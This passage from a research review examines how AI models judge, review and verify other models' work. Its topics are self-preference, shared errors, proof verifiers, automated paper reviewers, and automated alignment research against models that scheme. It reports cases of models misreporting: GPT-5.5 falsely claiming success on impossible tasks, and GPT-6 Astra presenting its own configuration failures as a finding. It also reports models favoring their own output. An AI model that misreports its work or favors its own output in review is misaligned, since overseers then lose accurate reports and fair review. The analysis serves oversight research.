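| A more distant sibling, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

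The bias therefore remained almost as strong when the judge's influence passed through an intermediate model. The drop for distant siblings is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also weaker judges. Choices closer to random would lower the score too.

The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the judges (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students). The judges may not have favored their own students, or they may have favored the same features in both students, since the score only measures differences between the judges. The other two pairs both included Gemini and had scores of 16% to 28%.

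Judges favored their students even though they did no better than guessing when asked to identify a student's answers. A simple classifier, however, could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting answers to remove their style lowered the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, which again suggests that judges prefer familiar features.

Leakage rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, and there was no clear safe level. Most developers don't disclose what they train on, so someone choosing a reviewer often can't rule out leakage.

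### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard.

On the Hugging Face questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM the figures were 60% and 33%. Even two students who had never met would agree more often than random picking predicts, because good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options.

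The differences between pairs of models are more useful for choosing a reviewer. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM than on the Hugging Face questions. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression implies 13.5 points more agreement on wrong answers on HELM, compared with 5.0 on Hugging Face. Two strong models from different companies could therefore share more errors than two average models from the same company. For one pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, wrong answers matched 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models.

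Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy, since they affect strong models more. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as agreeing on a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors can look like favoritism. They chose one model as the judge and used its answers as the key for grading the others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from its own family, and underrated more accurate ones. No model was given another's answers, so favoritism can't have caused the extra marks for models in the judge's family, which came only from making the same mistakes as the judge.

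### Similarity and judges' scores

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the following measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49 questions and both wrong on 9. If they also picked at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on 3 of those 9. The expected agreement is therefore 52%.

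Now suppose both models are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 16 of the 20, they agree on 76% of the questions, and their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.50. If they always give different wrong answers, they agree on 60%, and their similarity is 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, gives 0.52 in both cases because it counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong. The full version of the new measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, rather than just its choice.

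The experimenters had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% of its answers correct compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

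Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. But shared errors would produce the same pattern, so the result shows only that a similar reviewer is more lenient.

They also found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the difficulty of the remaining questions probably isn't the main reason for the trend.

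### Shared errors among recent judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one judge was wrong, a second judge was also wrong about 60% of the time.

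Using judges from different companies didn't lower the correlation between their errors. It averaged 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading judges and small open models, but the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs. When error rates differ that much, the correlation can't get far above 0.5, so the 0.07 isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

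Adding weak reviewers can make a panel more independent but still leave it less accurate than a smaller panel of strong reviewers. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading judges, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok had reached 93.3%.

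Wrong labels could inflate these correlations too. The risk seems greater on a second dataset about safety, where the same three judges matched the labels only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but its results couldn't show whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters was responsible.

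Other studies disagree on how much family matters. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The configurations differed in prompt as well as model, so some of the within-family pairs may be one model with two prompts. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an error consistency of 0.78 with a Gemma judge and 0.52 with a smaller Qwen judge. The larger Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

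These results are consistent with each other if similar ability matters at least as much as family. A small model can make different mistakes from a large one in the same family because it is worse at the task, but that isn't a good reason to choose it as a reviewer.

Correlations also depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasts miss in the same direction. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models had quite different faults when checking other agents' work. GPT-5.4 was too strict about coding tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked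 missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one.

### Juries and second reviewers

One remedy is to have several judges vote. In their study of such juries, Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples from one Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, an unlimited number of samples is equivalent to only about 1.05 independent reviewers. With the smallest Qwen3 judge, increasing the number of votes from one to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

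Juries that mixed families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. This agrees with Kohli, who found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, and with the five-family committee that still passed too many of GPT-5's coding failures.

Pairing a weak judge with a strong one can produce much higher accuracy than the weak judge reaches alone, even when the pair does no better than the strong judge alone. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3 4B debate GLM-5.1, a much stronger model from another company, and the pair reached 89.7% accuracy. Alone, Qwen3 4B had scored 61.7% and GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0%.

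Song tested whether a model from another company finds different errors. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the 30 pieces of work in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors. GPT-5.4's average F1 score was 32.1% when it saw only the work, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. The difference was not statistically significant. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%.

Combining two reviews made the benefit clearer. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

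Which model reviewed better also depended on the material. Claude had the higher F1 on code (40.7% against 29.8%), and GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 on technical tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, most often when they reported that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared auditors that read another model's reasoning and then give the final answer. Qwen2.5-72B first answered multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that most people had chosen option B. A model from another family then read the question and Qwen's full reasoning. For the same-family comparison, Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows final accuracy for each type of cue.

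| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |
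| Qwen2.5-72B (auditing Qwen2.5-7B) | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% | 80.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the auditor should come from a different family. Their data support this for GPT-4o, which beat the same-family pair on three of the four cues. But the same-family pair had a higher average than the other four outside auditors, even though it started from a weaker model's answers. The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, in which an equally strong model from the same family audits Qwen2.5-72B.

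Kimi K2.5's results are especially strange. With the majority cue, Qwen alone was right 83.0% of the time and Kimi alone 87.5%, but after Kimi audited Qwen's answers, only 40.0% were right. Kimi must have changed more than half of Qwen's right answers to wrong ones. Shared errors can't explain this, since both models usually got these questions right on their own. The cause may be the audit prompt or the way the program read Kimi's replies.

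Averaged over the four cues, Kimi alone was right 88.6% of the time, better than any pair in the table. Picking the best auditor for each type of cue gave 88.4% accuracy on a held-out half of the questions, but this requires knowing in advance which cue is present. Letting the stronger model answer without seeing the first model's reasoning would have been simpler here.

### How independent a rival's model is today

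Choosing an equally capable reviewer from another family usually helps. It should remove most of the bias toward related models, unless the reviewer learned from the writer's outputs, and it may catch some errors that a reviewer from the writer's family would miss. But it doesn't make the two models independent. In the earlier example of 100 results, a second reviewer missed 60% of the errors that the first had missed, about the rate among the leading judges on RewardBench, and so let through three times as many wrong results as an independent reviewer would have.

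The measured sizes of family bias are not reliable estimates for models in late 2026. They come from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, and they already varied widely between families. Current models could favor their own family more or less than these did. The mechanism of preference leakage is more likely to still apply, because it requires only that a model learns its teacher's style and that the judge scores that style higher.

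The 2025 finding that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes has held up with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although only in comparisons of short answers. None of these studies measured the correlation between models' errors on flawed research reports. It could be lower there if companies train their models to do research in different ways, or higher if the models learned the same methods from the same papers.

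## What has been observed in automated research systems

Most of the experiments described so far used exam questions, short answers or planted errors. In automated research systems, models produce proofs, papers and research plans that have no answer key, and the same models or others review them. Someone outside the system then has to decide whether the reviewer was right, and the strength of the evidence depends largely on who decides.

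### Proofs that one model wrote and checked

*QED* describes a system in which agents try to prove open mathematical statements without human help. Seven mathematicians or groups of mathematicians supplied 18 research projects that, as far as they knew, had no published solution. One agent, the prover, writes a complete proof. Verifier agents then check it in separate sessions, where they see only the problem and the proof. If they find a fault, the prover gets their report and tries again.

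The verifiers follow a long checklist. Before checking the argument step by step, they compare the original problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes, and they look up every cited source to see whether it contains the quoted theorem. The designers added these checks because models had replaced problems with easier ones without noting the change and had cited theorems that didn't exist.

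Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.5 both to write 214 candidate proofs and to verify them. The verifier accepted 17. Mathematicians reviewed those 17 and accepted them all.

This is an impressive result for a model checking its own work, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs this verifier accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs in a row would all be correct about one time in 20. The 17 were probably not independent either. In QED's more elaborate mode, where an agent first writes a plan, the successful runs covered 13 statements, ten of which came from a single project on fluid equations.

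*QED* calls this a false-positive rate of zero, meaning that no accepted proof was wrong. The false pass rate is a different measure that depends on how many of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, and there is no figure for that. If nearly all of them were wrong, the verifier stopped almost 200 wrong proofs and missed none. It may also have rejected sound proofs, which would waste money but wouldn't make the accepted proofs less reliable. The successful projects cost about $50 to $1,000 each.

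In early tests, models missed flaws in their own proofs, which the designers attributed to shared reasoning habits. But the verifier with no observed false passes was also the same model as the prover, so a more thorough procedure, perhaps with a stronger model, may have been enough without changing the model family. The designers didn't run the old procedure on the same 214 proofs, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The verifier also got external feedback by looking up cited theorems, so its checking wasn't purely intrinsic.

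A model can also approve a correct proof of the wrong problem. In a run separate from the 214 candidates, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and checked a solution that passed in the first round. The experts then found that the solution was a degenerate case that their own conditions had failed to rule out. They tightened the conditions, and the system found a solution that met them.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

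Google DeepMind's Aletheia had a much less reliable verifier. Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think, writes proofs, checks them in ordinary mathematical prose and revises them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 run on 700 problems that a website listed as open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team couldn't read 700 answers, so it used Aletheia's own verifier to narrow them down.

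| | QED with GPT-5.5 | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| What the study counted | Candidate proofs | Problems |
| Total | 214 | 700 |
| Passed by the system's verifier | 17 | 212 |
| Judged wrong by mathematicians | 0 | 137 |
| Judged correct by mathematicians | 17 | 63 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could settle, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed.

A verifier doesn't have to be terrible to produce a figure like that. If all 488 answers that the verifier didn't pass were wrong, it passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some of the 488 were right, the rate was higher. The better reviewer in the example of 100 research results accepted a similar share of the wrong results, 20%, but only 8.7% of the work it accepted was wrong. That figure was much lower because 70% of the results in the example were sound, compared with perhaps 9% of Aletheia's answers.

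But this doesn't explain why QED did better, because few of its candidate proofs were correct either. If all the proofs it rejected were wrong, 8% of the candidates were correct. A verifier that passed 22% of the 197 wrong proofs would have accepted about 43 of them, while QED's verifier accepted none.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. QED's figures are for single tries. Aletheia could revise its answer to a problem before the verifier's final verdict, and each revision gave a flawed proof another chance to pass. With a false pass rate of 4% per try, six tries would produce a wrong accepted answer 22% of the time.

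Other differences between the systems could also matter. QED's verifier looked up citations and used a model released months later. Aletheia's verifier only had to reduce the number of answers to what people could read, so its designers may have preferred a lenient filter that kept most of the right ones. Neither team reports running its verifier on the other's proofs, which would compare the two verifiers directly.

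Aletheia also misread problems. Only 13 of its 63 correct answers addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. Aletheia didn't have the website's list of conventions, so it sometimes chose the wrong meaning of a term that has several, such as "convolution".

Only five of the 13 seemed new, and three of those answered only part of the question. In five other cases Aletheia found a solution that had already been published, and in the remaining three it worked out a solution that was later found in the literature. Before the team finished searching the literature and consulting outside experts, it had counted as many as nine new solutions. Feng and colleagues found the literature search harder than checking the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of new solutions at four.

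### What a formal proof settles

If the prover writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a deterministic checker can accept or reject it. Such a checker would not have accepted the flawed arguments in Aletheia's 137 wrong answers. Feng and colleagues didn't rely on one because only a tiny part of research mathematics has been formalized in Lean, which limits the results a prover can use.

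The checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it only confirms that the statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. The checker would have accepted formal versions of the 50 answers to misread questions. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a difficult question that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misphrased it.

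Results published in 2026 differ widely in how they were checked. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems on August 1, all with Lean proofs. It also released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time. For a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. Expert reviewers judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Some assessors may have disagreed with the majority, so expert judgment is not a perfect check either.

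### An automated reviewer of machine-learning papers

Machine-learning research has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a paper's conclusion is justified. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Its Automated Reviewer writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference. The model then acts as area chair, reading all five reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

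The experimenters tested this reviewer on papers submitted to another leading conference, ICLR, and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. They tested papers from 2025 separately because the model couldn't have seen those decisions in training. For comparison, they used figures on how well human reviewers agreed with each other at NeurIPS in 2021. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

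| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the conference accepted | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. The balanced accuracies support that, but they don't show that the two make opposite kinds of error. People rejected about half of the papers that deserved acceptance by this standard. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of those that deserved rejection, three times the human rate.

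When a reviewer screens a large number of machine-written papers, leniency is the more serious fault. If 10 of 100 papers deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer at its 2025 rates would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, so 85% of its acceptances would be mistakes. A reviewer with the human rates would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. A conference's decision is also only a rough guide to correctness, because it depends partly on novelty and presentation.

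This test used papers written by people. The experimenters then used the reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist wrote with a range of language models. Scores rose steadily with the model's release date, which Yamada and colleagues take as strong evidence that future versions will do better. Newer models may well do better research, but they may also write more persuasively. The reviewer's agreement with conferences on human papers doesn't show that it can distinguish better research from more persuasive writing, or that it is fair to papers by its own model.

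Human reviewers gave the final verdict on only three of the system's papers, which the experimenters submitted to an ICLR workshop with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were machine-written, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The experimenters withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

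The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the experimenters had chosen the three papers after selecting the most promising ideas and results at each stage. The outcome roughly matches the Automated Reviewer's assessments, which rated papers from recent models as close to acceptable for a workshop on average, but three hand-picked papers can't validate a reviewer. The team's researchers also read the three papers and judged that none was good enough for the main conference. They list badly implemented ideas, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults.

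*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated the publication process with models as both authors and reviewers, and the reviewers overrated model-written papers. A simulation like this can reveal bias in particular models under particular prompts, but not how many flawed papers would be accepted at a real conference, where people also review, authors reply and chairs can overrule reviewers. The bias is self-preference only if a model overrates its own papers more than other models' papers.

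### Judging open-ended work

Much of a researcher's work never becomes a paper. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

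GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers in such a report can all be accurate, so to spot the error a reviewer has to ask why the runs failed and check the settings, as the writer should have done.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's staff decided what counted as better, so this finding is closer to harmful self-preference in real work than most laboratory evidence is.

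The cause of the model's preference for its own chart is still unclear. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 had packed too much information into a chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A model that considers crowded charts more informative would choose its own chart over the designer's, but it would also choose a crowded chart made by anyone else. Roytburg and colleagues' control, which replaces the judge's own output with an equally poor one from another model, could distinguish a preference for crowded charts from self-preference.

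When an experimenter can measure the result directly, a model's opinion of its work doesn't affect the score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains, after experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time.

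A research proposal has no results to measure yet, so its quality has to be judged. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) built a benchmark of such judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, and contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

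Another researcher would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were leading models on other tests.

With only 92 pairs, a judge that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and Baig and colleagues caution that so few pairs make it hard to compare models.

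Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when comparing such pairs, models pay too much attention to how closely a proposal answers the question. A laboratory choosing between plans for the same problem would be making this kind of comparison.

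Self-preference can't explain these low scores, at least not in any simple way, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. A judge with no favoritism could still be useless for choosing between them. The labels are also opinions about work that nobody has done, and the less popular proposal might have turned out better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from ICLR submissions and soundness scores from the conference's reviewers. Those scores are still opinions, but the reviewers had read the completed papers.

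### When the person who decides has worked with the model

People made the final judgment in nearly all these cases, so the evidence is only as reliable as their judgment was independent of the AI. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each analyzed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and, unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor.

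Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. Afterwards, more than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, because both options were reasonable. But it means a person's approval may add little to the model's opinion if they worked through the analysis together. The mathematicians who checked QED's and Aletheia's proofs were better placed to judge, because they came to a finished argument in which each step was either valid or not. The reviewers at the ICLR workshop were also independent, since they took no part in the research and didn't know which papers came from a machine.

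### Changing the reviewer while the research stays the same

QED, Aletheia and the AI Scientist each report how one reviewing procedure did on one body of work. When a wrong result got through, we can't tell whether the reviewer favored its own model's work, shared the author's mistake or was simply a poor reviewer. Separating these explanations requires giving the same research to several reviewers. Song did this with planted errors in code and tutorials, but few studies have done it with real research. TASTE did give the same proposals to models from several companies, but nearly all the models scored so close to chance that the results are little help in choosing a reviewer.

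QED could support such a comparison with little new software, because it can already run Claude, GPT and Gemini agents as verifiers. All three could check the 214 proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote. Mathematicians would then have to grade a random sample of the proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected. This grading would take the most effort, which is why the designers had limited their requests to experts.

Testing reviewers only on Aletheia's 137 flawed proofs would bias the comparison against Gemini. The set includes only proofs that Aletheia's verifier passed, so the verifier's false pass rate on them is 100% by construction, and almost any other reviewer would look better. A fair test needs wrong results collected without regard to any reviewer's verdict.

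The experiment would also need about 80 wrong results from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a reviewer passes 40% of its own model's wrong results and 20% of the other model's. The errors in the two sets should be about equally hard to catch, because a difference in difficulty could again look like favoritism.

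## What the evidence implies for alignment research by related models

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and to find out whether they do. Laboratories increasingly use their own models in this research, so a model may both produce and review the evidence that its successor is safe to release.

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that this could lead a laboratory to trust a dangerous model even if no model tries to sabotage the research.

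### The argument, step by step

They imagine a laboratory that uses each generation of models to study the next. At the end, it combines the findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The argument has five premises:

1. The assessment depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about behavior after release. Another is combining many findings whose uncertainties are related.
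2. Work on these tasks will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or models do it.
3. The errors will be harder to find in models' work. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people overlook. Models also make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more research than people can read closely, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
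4. Models with the same weights and training data make related errors, so many findings can fail together.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In alignment, a laboratory may discover a mistake only after it has released a misaligned model.

A laboratory could find a large body of research convincing after extensive human review and still be badly wrong about the next model.

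Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a reader begins with a 50% probability of scheming and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if, after all ten papers, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability of scheming is about 10%. That is a hundred times higher, even if no individual paper contains a mistake of its own.

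Bowkis and colleagues want models to do these tasks reliably before anyone depends on the results, but they don't conclude that laboratories should give up on automation. A laboratory could train models on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to tasks it can't grade, though it can't directly confirm that this has happened. It could also split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, but existing methods don't handle related evidence well when recombining the parts.

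### Which premises have experimental support

The first premise has partial support. The safety researchers in *TASTE* didn't always agree on which proposal was better, so the standards are unclear. But the argument depends on researchers being wrong in the same direction, which *TASTE* didn't test. If they make different mistakes, a panel of them will do better than one researcher.

The evidence strongly supports the fourth premise for copies of one model. It supports the premise less strongly for model families, because leading judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. However, these results come from short answers, not research reports.

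The third premise is the least tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This shows that models produce misleading work, but the testers could easily recognize it because they knew the tasks were impossible. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, as saying that training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work. This could plausibly make errors harder to catch. To test this, an experimenter would have to give reviewers flawed research by people and by models, with errors of similar seriousness, and compare how many they find in each.

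The conclusion is also untested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having models forecast sets of related events, since a model that combines related evidence badly should be overconfident. They also suggest having one team use a model to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them.

### Replies to the argument

People share errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light waves traveled through an invisible medium, the aether. Transformer describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that influenced the field for nearly 20 years despite clear evidence of fraud. So related errors are a reason to prefer human researchers only if models' errors are more closely related than people's or harder to correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect both, but there is no human baseline for comparison.

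Human authors are also weak critics of their own methods, so a model that reviews its own paper should be compared with an author who does the same. Scientific journals don't rely on authors to review their own work, and an editor can choose a reviewer who trained elsewhere and would like to see the theory fail. A laboratory that uses one model for everything can't choose such a reviewer.

Another reply is that people who know machine-written research contains errors will give it less weight, so the main harm would be wasted work rather than false confidence. This is probably right where the errors are common and visible. It is less reassuring if reviewers don't know how much to discount the research, because they would first have to measure its error rate to find out.

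Some alignment research may also be easier to check than the argument suggests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, points out that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is more optimistic still. In *Alignment Is Not Solved* (2026), he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable because people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Because that model would be about human-level, researchers could still read and understand its work.

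Leike thinks this goal is close. Anthropic's models improved a lot on automated alignment audits during 2025, often after simple changes to training. Several areas of alignment research also have numerical measures of progress. In areas without such measures, a laboratory could let models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times.

The audits are weaker evidence than they may seem, because one model sets up each scenario and another judges the outcome. Leike calls them very imperfect and also relies on fixed tests and users' impressions. Replication has a similar limit. It exposes lucky results, but replications that all use the same faulty measure will confirm the same wrong conclusion. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards, despite working on them for much of the year.

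A reader commenting on the post raises the problem of correlated errors. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, and research by one model or a few related ones would lose this protection. The reader also points out that a project involves small judgments throughout, such as what to plot or which patterns to report, so nobody can check each one. In GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot at Epoch AI, one such judgment, a badly chosen output limit, produced a false finding.

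For now, people evaluate the important results and can change the instructions when they notice a recurring error. This should work for errors that people notice, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether models' errors are unusually hard to see.

### Two studies with outside scoring

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers tested the part of Leike's argument that concerns measurable work. Both studies used external scores to evaluate the agents.

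Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who must supervise a model more capable than they are. The score was

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

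where each term is an accuracy. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, and a new method brings it to 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

The agents sent their predictions to a server that held the correct labels. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on the same problem, predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

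The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that suited the test questions, and results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by only half a point, which could be noise.

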